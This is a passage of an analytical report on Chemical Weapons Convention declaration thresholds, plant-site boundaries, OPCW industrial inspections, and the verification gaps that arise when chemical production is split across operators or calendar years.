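The OPCW's worldwide counts of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites therefore combine declarations that may use different tests. A country that applies the threshold to each plant will tend to declare fewer sites than a country with the same factories that applies it to the whole site. The difference is probably small, because it affects only sites where several plants handle the same chemical and none exceeds the threshold alone.

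### Adding up over several years

The Schedule 2 rule covers a longer period than the others. A state must declare a site that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, or that is expected to exceed it in the next one. The Schedule 3 rule covers only the previous year and the next year, and the rule for DOCs covers only the previous year.

The threshold applies to each of the three years separately. For thiodiglycol, the threshold is one tonne. A site that processed 0.6 tonnes in each of three years would not exceed it in any year, even though the total would be 1.8 tonnes. If the site instead processed 1.2 tonnes in the first year and none afterwards, it would remain declarable for all three years.

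The declaration contains figures for only one year. For the 2024 declaration, BIS tells companies to check their records for 2022, 2023 and 2024 but to report only what happened in 2024.

### What a declared Schedule 2 site reports

Once a Schedule 2 site is declarable, the OPCW expects figures for the whole site, including plants that are not declarable themselves. In the OPCW's example, a site buys a Schedule 2 part B chemical in almost pure form and mixes it with an equal amount of other ingredients to make its product. The main plant processes 5.24 tonnes of the chemical in a year, and a pilot plant processes another 139 kg for a development programme.

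The site should report 5.24 + 0.139 = 5.379 tonnes, which becomes 5.38 tonnes because the OPCW rounds quantities of scheduled chemicals to three significant figures. The site enters zero for production and consumption, since it only mixes the chemical.

The site also bought 10 tonnes of the chemical from a local trader. It reports no imports, because the trader was the one who imported the chemical. The site exported 1.902 tonnes of the mixture directly to customers abroad. Half of this is the Schedule 2 chemical, so the site reports exports of 0.951 tonnes.

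That last figure is below the one-tonne threshold, but the site still has to report it. If a site exceeds the threshold for producing, processing or consuming a Schedule 2 chemical, OPCW asks for exact quantities for all three activities and for imports and exports, even if a quantity is zero.

An American company would report different numbers for the same site. BIS asks for processing data from declared plants only, so the company would report 5.24 tonnes and leave out the pilot plant. For exports, BIS counts the whole site, but only if the total exceeds the threshold, so the company would not report the 0.951 tonnes. The differences are small here, but a company with many small plants at one site could leave out much more.

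The example also offers some evidence for the per-plant reading in the dispute over the threshold. OPCW describes the site as having one declared plant, even though the two plants together exceed one tonne. The pilot plant's 139 kg is well below the threshold. Under the British examples, the pilot plant would need its own record.

### Chemicals that never leave the equipment

Some factories make a scheduled chemical and use it up in the next step without collecting it. Phosgene, a First World War poison gas now on Schedule 3, is a common example. A plant may make it in one vessel and feed it straight into another, where it reacts to form something else.

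The Convention's member states decided in 2004 that this "captive use" counts as production of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical if the chemical is stable enough for the company to isolate, even though the company does not isolate it in normal operation. By-products and waste products count on the same terms. Companies might never weigh such a chemical, so the OPCW lets them base their Schedule 2 declarations on a theoretical calculation.

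A scheduled chemical counts towards a plant's production even if the plant immediately turns it into something else. If a plant makes 40 tonnes of phosgene and converts all of it into another chemical, it has still produced 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the state must declare the site. If the plant does the same with 40 tonnes of acetone, and the final product is a discrete organic chemical (DOC), the acetone does not count. The stricter rule makes sense for scheduled chemicals, because a plant that makes 40 tonnes of phosgene as an intermediate could probably be adapted to collect it.

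A company can also repeatedly reuse a Schedule 2 chemical by recovering it at the end of a process and returning it to the start. Under a 1997 decision, the amount consumed is the quantity present at the beginning plus whatever the company adds during the year to replace losses, regardless of the number of cycles. A plant that starts with 800 kg of a part B chemical and adds 300 kg has therefore consumed 1.1 tonnes, which is above the threshold. The OPCW describes such processes on a declarable scale as very rare.

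### Plants that make several kinds of chemical

Many chemical plants switch between products. The rule for mixed plant sites also applies to a single "mixed plant". Such a plant may make different kinds of chemicals at different times on one production line, or at the same time on several lines.

Each chemical counts only towards its own threshold. Suppose a plant makes 1.5 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the spring, 40 tonnes of triethanolamine in the summer and 190 tonnes of acetone over the rest of the year. The state must declare the site for thiodiglycol under the Schedule 2 rules and for triethanolamine under the Schedule 3 rules. The site makes 231.5 tonnes in total, but it is not an OCPF because only the 190 tonnes of acetone are unscheduled.

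A plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical is not mixed just because it makes a DOC in the early steps, or because a small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical forms alongside the product. In the second case, the OPCW classifies the plant under either Schedule 2 or Schedule 3, depending on how concentrated the Schedule 2 chemical is.

### Diluted chemicals

Whether a scheduled chemical counts also depends on its concentration. The exemption for mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 part B chemical also covers Schedule 3 chemicals. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine has made 40 tonnes of triethanolamine and is declarable. If it makes 200 tonnes of a mixture with 30 per cent triethanolamine, none of the 60 tonnes in the mixture counts.

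The UK government requires a declaration for a Schedule 2 chemical if its concentration exceeds the limit "at any point in the operation", even if the final product is diluted below that limit.

The limits for Schedule 2 part A chemicals are lower because these chemicals are more toxic. Under the OPCW rules, mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of the chemical are always exempt. Mixtures containing between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and one tonne for the others. The UK government's limit is 1 per cent, with no allowance for small quantities. According to the BIS handbook, only mixtures containing about 10 per cent or more count, but the US regulations take precedence if the two differ.

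The table shows whether a plant would be declarable if it processed a part A chemical other than BZ in a 5 per cent mixture.

| Amount of the chemical per year | OPCW guidance | British guidance | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | No | Yes | No |
| 2 tonnes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Convention has no such exemption for DOCs, because the member states agreed on concentration limits only for scheduled chemicals. A site that synthesises 6,000 tonnes of a 4 per cent solution has made 240 tonnes of a DOC and is above the 200-tonne threshold. The UK government nevertheless applies a 5 per cent limit to mixtures containing DOCs and asks companies with weak mixtures to contact the National Authority. A British site could therefore make the 240 tonnes without having to declare them.

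## How inspectors check the boundary and the total

Companies draw their own site boundaries and calculate their own totals, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check some of them. Of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, the OPCW lists 137 at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 11 at Schedule 1 facilities.

At every site, inspectors check that activities match the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals to weapons. The treaty text published by the OPCW sets different limits for each kind of site.

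| Rule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Most inspections per site per year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly limit for the whole country | None | Shared with OCPFs | Shared with Schedule 3 |
| Facility agreement | Normally | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |
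| Access to records | Required | By agreement | By agreement |

The time limits exclude the briefings before and after the inspection.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The Secretariat chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect according to risk. A site above the verification threshold should receive its first inspection within a year of first declaring its activity. During that visit, inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site usually stores, how much it could produce, and how easily someone could convert it to make toxic chemicals. The Secretariat uses the results to decide how often to return. In 2024 it inspected 42 of the 229 eligible Schedule 2 sites, a rate of one visit per site every five or six years.

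The Secretariat chooses which Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect by a weighted random draw. The weights reflect geographical balance and what the Secretariat knows about each site. For OCPFs, the Convention adds proposals from member states, on a basis the states were to agree later. The Secretariat may also decide how to divide its effort between PSF-plants and other plants, unless the states decide this themselves.

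The Secretariat knows little about an OCPF before the first visit. The declaration gives the site's main activities, the approximate number of plants that make DOCs, and a production range of under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. It also gives the number of PSF-plants and their production ranges. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK National Authority guide for British companies, the OPCW's selection algorithms use this data and the date of the site's last inspection, if any.

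A site's declared size and number of plants can therefore affect its chance of selection. The treaty does not specify the weights, but sites with more plants or higher production presumably receive more weight because they offer more places to make a banned chemical. In the production field, North's 273 tonnes would look the same as 900 tonnes because both are in the lowest range. But if North wrongly included South's plant D, the extra plant might make North's selection more likely.

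The boundary also determines how many entries a group of plants has in the draw. Twenty tenants of an industrial park, each with its own OCPF, have 20 entries. If the state wrongly declared the park as one site, the park would have a single entry with many plants. Its overall chance of a visit would probably fall unless the extra plants raised that entry's weight enough to compensate.

The number of declared sites also limits how many inspections a country can receive. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together, the yearly maximum is 3 plus 5 per cent of the number of sites the country has declared in those two categories, capped at 20. The formula reaches the cap at 340 sites.

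| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Maximum inspections per year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 66 | 6 | 9% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 642 | 20 | 3% |

The last row is India. *Declarations*, from India's CWC National Authority, lists 40 Schedule 3 facilities and 602 OCPFs for 2023. Even if the OPCW used the full allowance every year and never visited a site twice, it would need 32 years to inspect them all.

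The second row roughly matches Britain's situation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 organisations that declared DOC production in 2025 and none that declared Schedule 3 production. The report counts organisations rather than plant sites, so the true limit could be higher if some of them have several sites. By this count, Britain received the maximum number of inspections in 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2024, but three in 2025, when the limit was six.

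From 2015 to 2025 the OPCW carried out an average of about 5.4 DOC inspections a year for every 100 British organisations that declared DOCs. At that rate, inspectors would visit each one about every 18 years. Inspectors are more likely to visit a chemical plant in Britain than a similar one in India, largely because India has more plants.

The OPCW inspected about 3 per cent of eligible OCPFs in 2024 and slightly under 3 per cent of eligible Schedule 3 sites. A company that declares the wrong number of plants could easily go decades without an OPCW inspection.

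### From the notice to the briefing

Suppose the draw selects North's OCPF. The OPCW notifies the government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site, and the government must acknowledge the notice within an hour. The notice identifies the site, the inspectors and the type of inspection, and gives the time and place of the team's arrival in the country.

In Britain, the National Authority telephones the company immediately. The Authority says an inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they will take samples. Two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory usually accompany them.

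The inspectors carry a mandate, a set of instructions from the OPCW's Director-General that names the site and the aims of the inspection. They must not go beyond it. A mandate for North's site does not cover D, which belongs to South's site.

The visit begins with a briefing by the company of up to three hours, though the guide says one hour is usually enough. It also warns companies that the inspectors arrive with "little, if any, knowledge" of the site and its processes, because companies do not declare this information.

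For an OCPF, the briefing may be the first time inspectors see the site's outline. North shows them a map and points out A, B and C. The inspectors therefore start from the company's account of the boundary and have to look for evidence against it.

The guide asks British companies to prepare some documents that would help inspectors check the boundary and the total. One is a list of all the plants on the site, including undeclared ones, with the approximate output of each. Others are proof of the site's owner, operator and address, such as a company registration, a lease, a council tax bill or a telephone bill.

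A lease could show that South occupies the land under D, but not who decides what D makes. The organisation charts also requested in the guide would be more useful for that, because they show whom D's manager reports to. The inspectors could ask the manager too. They have the right to interview any of the site's staff in the presence of government representatives, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists that a question is relevant, the team puts it to the government in writing, and the government replies.

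After the briefing, the inspectors may tour the site before agreeing on an inspection plan with the company and the government escorts. The plan sets out which areas they want to see and in what order. On a large site, they may split into two groups.

### Where the inspectors can go

During the visit, the boundary determines which buildings the inspectors can ask to enter. The Convention gives inspectors a general right of "unimpeded access" to the inspection site, but more specific rules for each kind of site take precedence.

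| Place | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants on which the inspection focuses | By right | By right | By right, but the state can manage access |
| Other parts of the plant site | The state must grant access to clear up an ambiguity, under the facility agreement or managed access | As far as both sides agree | As far as both sides agree |
| Neighbouring plants outside the site | No right of access | No right of access | No right of access |

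The bottom row follows from the wording of the rules, which provide for access to "other parts of the plant site" but not to places beyond it. If North ran D, D would be part of the site, and if it also made DOCs, the inspectors would focus on it along with A, B and C. Because South runs D, the inspectors have no right to enter it, even though North's boiler house supplies its steam.

Leaving a plant out of the boundary by mistake therefore also makes it harder to inspect. Suppose North controlled D but told the OPCW that South did. The inspectors could ask for an explanation, because they have the right to request clarification of any ambiguity that arises during the visit. If a question about a building remained unresolved, they could have the building photographed only if it was within the inspection site, and whether D was within the site would be the point in dispute.

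The rules also differ in how they identify the plants to inspect. At Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, inspectors focus on the declared plants, whose names and locations the state has given. At an OCPF, they focus on the plants that make DOCs, whether or not the company has counted them. If inspectors suspected that a fourth building at North made acetone, they could argue that it was one of these plants. The government could reply that the building was another part of the site, where access depends on agreement.

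In practice, inspectors can get more access than the treaty requires. The British guide tells companies to grant full access to the areas inspectors want to visit, subject to confidentiality. These typically include control rooms, pilot plants, disused plants, laboratories, warehouses, waste-treatment works, and even fire stations and security offices.

*Chemical Industry Inspections*, an older training manual from India's CWC National Authority for the officials who escort inspectors, gives more cautious advice. It describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour" and reminds escorts to protect the company's confidential information when they negotiate access to records and other areas. Inspectors have the same treaty rights in both countries, but the two sets of instructions could lead to quite different visits.

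The visit to shared facilities can help inspectors check the boundary. The British guide reproduces the OPCW's template for recording inspection findings at OCPFs, which has headings for storage, waste treatment, maintenance, utilities, laboratories and the medical centre. These headings cover nearly all the examples of common infrastructure in the definition of a plant site. The template also suggests a site diagram where this helps to "delineate the plant site", and has a field for what the site is "situated within". An inspector could use the diagram and this field to record that North's site lies inside a fence shared with South.

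### Managed access and facility agreements

Managed access lets a state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A company can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment or log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

Another method lets the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter. This keeps most buildings out of view while making it risky to hide something in any of them. But it is less useful for checking the number of plants, because the inspectors would have to take the company's word for what was in the buildings they did not enter.

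A state that restricts access must still make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden objects or areas are harmless. For example, it might partly uncover equipment or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The UK National Authority advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests for information.

A facility agreement settles many of these questions in advance. The state and the OPCW should conclude one within 90 days of the first inspection at a Schedule 2 site, unless they agree it isn't needed. It covers the frequency and intensity of inspections and the detailed procedures for them. India's CWC National Authority tells its escorts that the agreement sets the boundaries of the inspectors' access.

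A facility agreement can define the inspection site, so both sides have a written boundary for later visits. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) have no such agreement unless the state requests one. Without one, each new inspection team may have to work out the boundary from the company's map, previous reports and what it sees at the site.

### Checking the number of plants and the total

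At North, the inspectors have to decide whether A and B are two plants or one, because this determines whether the site's total is 273 tonnes or 153 tonnes. In its template, the OPCW asks for each plant's process, equipment, structure and directly associated infrastructure. These details would help the inspectors decide by showing, for example, whether A and B had separate control rooms and stores, and whether a pipe connected them.

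The inspectors then review the records. For an OCPF, the British guide says they check the declared total for the previous calendar year and may look at records up to the date of the visit. They can compare batch records with raw material purchases, product deliveries, maintenance logs and waste records. If A's batch records showed 120 tonnes but it had bought enough raw materials for 300, the inspectors would want to know why.

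Under the treaty, access to an OCPF's records depends on agreement between the inspectors and the state. British law strengthens the inspectors' position, because a company can face prosecution for failing to keep adequate records or allow sufficient access.

Inspectors do not need an exact total for an OCPF, because the state declares only a range. The difference between 273 and 300 tonnes, for example, would not matter. A mistake matters if it puts the site in the wrong range or hides that the site made no more than 200 tonnes. For North, miscounting the plants is therefore more serious than a small weighing error.

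Schedule 2 sites declare exact quantities, and inspectors check them with a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical the site started with or received with the amount it used, sold, lost or still has. Suppose a site started the year with 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol and bought another 40 tonnes. If it used 38 tonnes, sold 5 and had 6 left at the end of the year, one tonne would be missing. The inspectors would look for it in the waste records or ask whether some had evaporated or spilled. A missing tonne would matter because it equals the declaration threshold for thiodiglycol.

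In Britain, this exercise normally covers the previous three calendar years at a Schedule 2 site but only one year at a Schedule 3 site. Inspectors also do a mass balance at Schedule 3 sites, although the state declares only a range for these chemicals.

The OPCW puts about twice as much work into a Schedule 2 inspection as into an OCPF inspection. In 2024, inspections averaged 18 inspector-days at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 8 at OCPFs. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day, so eight inspector-days is just under three days' work for a team of three.

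### Sampling

Inspectors can test samples for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. The treaty says sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites and "may be undertaken" at the others. But the UK National Authority says inspectors use sampling only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites.

The company's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch. The inspectors prefer to analyse them on site, and according to the British guide they should be given about 20 square metres of laboratory space for their equipment. If the results at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF remain ambiguous, the OPCW can send samples to an outside laboratory only if the state agrees.

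One of the three British DOC inspections in 2025 included sampling, as did one in 2024. Sampling was a useful check for banned chemicals, but it would not have helped inspectors check the 200-tonne total. A sample from North's tank might show that the tank held only acetone, but not how much acetone North had made during the year.

### Findings and corrections

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives the government and the company its preliminary findings. For an OCPF, the template for these findings lists the declared and verified information side by side, including the site's operator, address, main activities, production range, number of DOC plants and number of PSF-plants. The company can point out mistakes in the draft. The team leader then signs the document, and a government representative countersigns to acknowledge it.

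The inspectors have ten days to prepare a final report. The government can add written comments, and the report must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

The UK National Authority describes three grades of problem:

- "Gather further information" covers minor differences, such as a wrong address, operator, production range or number of plants. The OPCW usually recommends that the state correct these in its next declaration.
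- An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. Examples include an undeclared plant with declarable activities, an undeclared scheduled chemical or a considerably inaccurate quantity. The state may have to correct its declaration and submit it again.
- An "uncertainty" means that the inspectors could not complete an essential check, for example because the company lacked adequate records or did not let them see enough to rule out production of a Schedule 1 chemical.

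If North had declared four plants instead of three, the inspectors would probably record this under the first grade. If they found that plant C had also made 50 tonnes of an undeclared Schedule 3 chemical, this would probably be an issue requiring further attention.

Minor differences are common, particularly at OCPFs and on first inspections. This fits the complaint in the OPCW's handbook that states often confuse plants with units. More serious issues are relatively rare, and uncertainties are very rare. When one arises, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. If the state can't resolve it, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body.

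Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five inspections in 2025, including those at military facilities, ended without unresolved issues. Some declarations could still have been wrong, because inspectors could have recorded an error in a declared production range and closed the matter before they left.

### What outsiders can learn from the results

The Convention requires inspectors to keep their reports confidential. The OPCW can publish general information, but it normally needs a state's consent to publish details about that state. The public can therefore learn how many sites the OPCW inspected, but usually not which ones or how an inspector drew a site's boundary.

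This makes it hard to study disagreements over where a site ends. If North's government and the inspectors disagreed about D, the report would probably record the dispute under "pending issues", where the template has room for both sides' positions. The government could add its own comments in an annex. The two sides could then settle the dispute privately, and other companies with the same layout would learn nothing from it.

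In 2024, inspectors visited 137 OCPFs and found that three were wrongly listed as inspectable. If those 137 were a random sample, plausibly 0.5 to 6 per cent of all OCPFs, or about 20 to 280 sites, are wrongly listed in this way. The real uncertainty is greater, because the OPCW is more likely to select some sites than others.

The published figures also don't show why the three sites were on the list. A company might have counted a polymer as a DOC, or treated two units as separate plants and counted an intermediate it should have left out.

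### Sites that nobody declared

The Secretariat selects only declared sites for routine inspection, so these inspections are poorly suited to finding sites that are missing from the list, though they can find sites that should not be on it. Inspectors may discover an undeclared plant inside a declared site, but they do not search the surrounding area for others.

The inspectors might still come across a clue. If North bought 400 tonnes of a DOC from a local manufacturer, its delivery notes could name a company that was not on the OPCW's list. But their mandate would cover only North's site, and they could request only the information needed for that inspection, so they could not follow the delivery back to the supplier's factory.

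A routine inspection also might not reveal that a site had gone undeclared for years. Suppose a company had made 500 tonnes of acetone every year since 2015 but first submitted a declaration in 2025, for its 2024 production. Inspectors who visited that year would check the 2024 figure and more recent records. The declaration could pass as accurate, although the site should have appeared on nine earlier lists.

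Each state is therefore mainly responsible for finding such sites. The Secretariat can help a state compile its list of OCPFs and consult with it about whether the list is complete, but only if the state asks. If another state suspects an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection, though no state did so in 2024.

In Britain, the number of organisations declaring DOC production fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. Closures and mergers probably explain much of the fall, but inspecting the sites that are still declared cannot show whether any organisation kept producing after it stopped declaring.

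## How production can stay below the thresholds

A site can drop off the list of declared sites even if the company keeps making the same chemicals in the same tanks. The thresholds apply to what one operator makes in one place in one calendar year, so the total counted toward a threshold can fall when a company sells a plant, moves it or changes its schedule. Inspectors on routine visits go only to declared sites, so they will not normally find these plants.

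### Selling or moving a plant

North's three plants make 273 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) a year. Suppose North sells plant A to an independent company called East. East's managers run A and sell its 120 tonnes to North, which receives them through the same pipe as before. East's site now makes 120 tonnes and North's makes 153. No equipment has moved, but neither site exceeds 200 tonnes, so the state declares neither.

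The result depends on which plant North sells.

| Plant sold | North's new total | Buyer's total | What the state declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 273 tonnes | – | A, B and C as one site |
| A | 153 tonnes | 120 tonnes | Nothing |
| B | 173 tonnes | 100 tonnes | Nothing |
| C | 220 tonnes | 53 tonnes | A and B as one site |

North would get the same totals if it kept the plant but moved it far enough away to form a separate site. If C moved across town, its 53 tonnes would no longer count toward the total, and the state would declare only A and B. C is the only one of the three plants that makes PSF-chemicals, so the list would omit the plant that would probably interest a weapons inspector most.

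If North sold A on paper but its managers still ran it, A would still count towards North's total. A long supply contract is harder to judge. East might hire the staff and run the control room, while the contract obliged it to make one chemical in amounts North set each month. The definition of a plant site does not specify how much a customer can dictate about production before it becomes the operator.

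An honest company has little reason to do any of this just to avoid a declaration. For "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), declaring means one short form a year and a small chance of a one-day visit. Companies sell and move plants for much larger commercial reasons, and the drop in the count is usually a side effect. Someone planning to make a weapon would gain more from avoiding a declaration.

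### Spreading production over plants, chemicals and years

The 30-tonne threshold for PSF-chemicals is easier to stay below, because it applies to each chemical at each plant separately. A company can divide one chemical between two plants, or make several chemicals in one plant. A single plant could make 28 tonnes each of seven phosphorus compounds in a year, 196 tonnes in total, without exceeding either this threshold or the 200-tonne one. That production would go undeclared, while a site that made 201 tonnes of acetone would have to be declared. Companies that make pesticide or drug ingredients to order might produce a mix like this without thinking about the Convention.

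If A and B merged into one plant, North's total would fall to 153 tonnes. But merging two plants that make the same PSF-chemical can take their combined output above 30 tonnes. A merger could therefore take a company with both kinds of production below one threshold and above the other.

A site can also stay below a threshold by splitting production across two calendar years. If it makes 40 tonnes of a DOC each month from October to March, it produces 240 tonnes in six months but only 120 tonnes in each calendar year. It is never declarable if it makes nothing else in those two years. Even the three-year rule for Schedule 2 chemicals does not prevent such splitting.

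### Whether splitting breaks a rule

The Convention's definition of a plant site and its thresholds do not depend on motive. If East really runs A, the state can declare neither site and still comply, even if North sold the plant only to avoid a declaration.

Article I of the Convention does prohibit a state from helping or encouraging anyone to do what the treaty bans. The U.S. government reads this as preventing a state from using other entities, such as companies, to get around its obligations. The rule would apply to a government that set up two small firms to make nerve agent, but not to an acetone maker that sold a plant, because the Convention doesn't limit how much acetone can be made for peaceful purposes.

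A chemical weapon is illegal even if production at the site that made it stayed below the declaration thresholds.

National law can add penalties for false reporting. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) warn that companies commit an offence if, without a reasonable excuse, they ignore a notice requiring a declaration, or if they knowingly give false or misleading information. North could commit the second offence if it pretended to have sold A. If the sale was real, both companies could answer truthfully. The Convention sets a minimum, so a state could also count plants under common ownership together.

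The OPCW's published figures can't show whether any company has split a site on purpose. They count the sites that states have declared, and a successful split removes the site from that count. In Britain's yearly totals, the sale of A would look like a closure, because one fewer organisation would declare DOCs.

### What the Secretariat sees when a site drops out

If the state replaces its whole list of OCPFs each year, as most states do, North's entry disappears. The OPCW encourages states to report when a site drops below the threshold, and its form has a code for this, but reporting is voluntary. In the handbook, the OPCW also asks states to explain demergers that change a site's code. But after the sale of A, neither part needs to be declared, so the state has no new code to explain.

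The gap is easier to notice for scheduled chemicals, because the Secretariat expects a declaration from any site that was recently above the threshold. Several states send nothing when such a site drops below it, and the Secretariat can't tell whether the site's output has fallen or the state has forgotten to declare it. The handbook strongly recommends that states at least list these sites.

According to the handbook, states sometimes identify a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site only after it has operated for several years, and then submit only the latest declaration. Inspectors may discover the missing declarations on their first visit. The state should then correct its declarations for all the earlier years, including its national totals, as far as records allow.

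### National totals

Aggregate national data do not depend on where one site ends and another begins. A state declares these totals for each chemical without naming companies. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it declares how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it declares how much the country produced, imported and exported.

Suppose that A and B each also make 25 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. In Britain, which adds up production across a site, North would have to declare 50 tonnes. After the sale of A, North and East would each make 25 tonnes, and neither would have a declarable Schedule 3 site. The national total would still include the 50 tonnes.

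The Secretariat can compare a national total with the amounts from declared sites. Suppose a country reports producing 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol but declares no site that makes it. If the country adds up production across each site, a site can make at most one tonne without having to be declared, so at least ten sites must be making it. That many small producers would be surprising, and the Secretariat might ask about them. If the country instead applies the threshold to each plant, as the United States does, one site with ten plants could account for the whole amount.

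For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Secretariat could also check whether production and imports roughly cover consumption and exports. A large shortfall would suggest an unreported source, though companies might have used old stock. The Secretariat cannot do the same check for Schedule 3 chemicals, because states do not report national consumption of them.

These comparisons work only if the state collects data from small producers. A state that asked only declarable sites for their figures would miss both North's 25 tonnes and East's. Member states have agreed guidelines on how to report the data, but each state decides how to collect them. For national production of Schedule 3 chemicals, the OPCW notes that states have not agreed on any guidelines.

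Britain avoids this problem by requiring every producer of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to report, "regardless of the volumes involved". Companies must also name their British suppliers and customers for these chemicals. If East failed to report, one of its customers might still name it. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the National Authority contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect information on chemical activities.

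Other states may collect much less. OPCW (2025) counted 130 member states with laws covering all the initial measures it tracks and 36 with laws covering some of them. The remaining 27 had not adopted such laws or had not sent the information.

National totals also leave out unscheduled DOCs. In the original example, none of North's chemicals is on a Schedule, so the sale of A removes all 273 tonnes from the state's declarations. The British lists of suppliers and customers would not help, because they cover only scheduled chemicals.

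### Matching imports with exports

National production totals come from the same companies that might fail to report, but trade figures come from two states. When one state declares an export, the Secretariat can check whether the other declared the import. If the two figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold, the Secretariat writes to both states.

In the handbook's example, one state reports exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine to another, which reports importing 100 tonnes. A third state reports sending the same importer 40 tonnes, but the importer has no record of them. By tracing the missing 40 tonnes, the importer's National Authority could find a company it did not know about.

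Most of the known causes of discrepancies between two states' trade declarations are ordinary reporting problems rather than signs of a hidden factory. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two states report it in different years. Someone may confuse dimethyl phosphite with diethyl phosphite, or mistype one digit of a chemical's registry number. States also use different concentration limits for mixtures, and some traders do not know that they have to report. The OPCW describes these discrepancies as a major and long-standing problem, but finds errors in national production figures relatively infrequent. Production errors may be found less often partly because no other state has a figure to compare.

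To resolve a discrepancy, a National Authority can check its own records, ask customs officials, go back to the companies and then consult the other state. Commercial secrecy can make the last step difficult. Some states can't legally share details of a shipment, though they may be able to give an approximate date or the port of entry.

A buyer can avoid this check by spreading imports over several countries, but not by spreading them over several companies, because the importing state adds the companies' imports together. Suppose a state imports 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of five countries. It has to declare the 100-tonne total, but it reports each country's share only as less than 30 tonnes. If one of the exporting countries failed to report its 20 tonnes, the difference would be too small to prompt a letter.

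For North, matching trade records would reveal nothing about the sale of A. East's product, which is not a scheduled chemical, goes by pipe to a neighbour in the same country. If East exported triethanolamine, the records might show that the country had an exporter, but not where East's site was or who ran it.

### Asking for clarification

The Secretariat can ask a state to clarify a declaration. Member states have agreed that an initial response should come within 90 days. If missing information prevents the Secretariat from telling whether a site is open to inspection, it sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council if it has no reply after 90. This process works best for errors in a declaration. After the sale of A, neither site has a declaration, and the Secretariat may have nothing to ask except why North is no longer on the list.

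States can also question each other under Article IX. In October 2021, 45 states asked Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny and gave it ten days to reply (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made another request in March 2026, after concluding that Navalny had died in prison from a different poison, epibatidine. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that Russia replied eight days later and that France wrote again in May.

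Both requests concerned the alleged use of a poison, which is much more serious than an undeclared factory. Another state could ask about North in the same way, but the truthful answer would be that North sold a plant and neither company now makes more than 200 tonnes. That would resolve the question without putting either site back on the list.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can take place at an undeclared site, so it could reach plants that routine inspectors never visit. But no state had requested one as of July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for other missions to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine.

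The Secretariat trains for challenge inspections, but many states have not made the practical arrangements for them. At the end of May 2025, 51 states had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no records of the radio frequencies available to them. These gaps could delay an urgent inspection.

A challenge inspection is also meant to resolve concerns about possible non-compliance. If a state suspected that East was making sarin in plant A, it could request one regardless of the size of East's declared output. But if it suspected only that North had sold A to avoid filing a declaration, it would have no breach to allege. Inspectors would find two companies lawfully making 120 and 153 tonnes of ordinary chemicals.

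The table compares what each check would show after the sale of A.

| Check | North's original chemicals | With 25 tonnes of triethanolamine at each of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Nothing | 50 tonnes, if the state counts small producers |
| Matching imports and exports | Nothing | Foreign trade only |
| Clarification from the state | The sale, if someone asks | The sale, if someone asks |
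| Challenge inspection | What each plant makes, if a state suspects a breach | The same |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, in computing, verifiers would similarly have to check declared data centres and rule out both hidden ones and large, decentralised collections of chips.

### Whether small plants matter most

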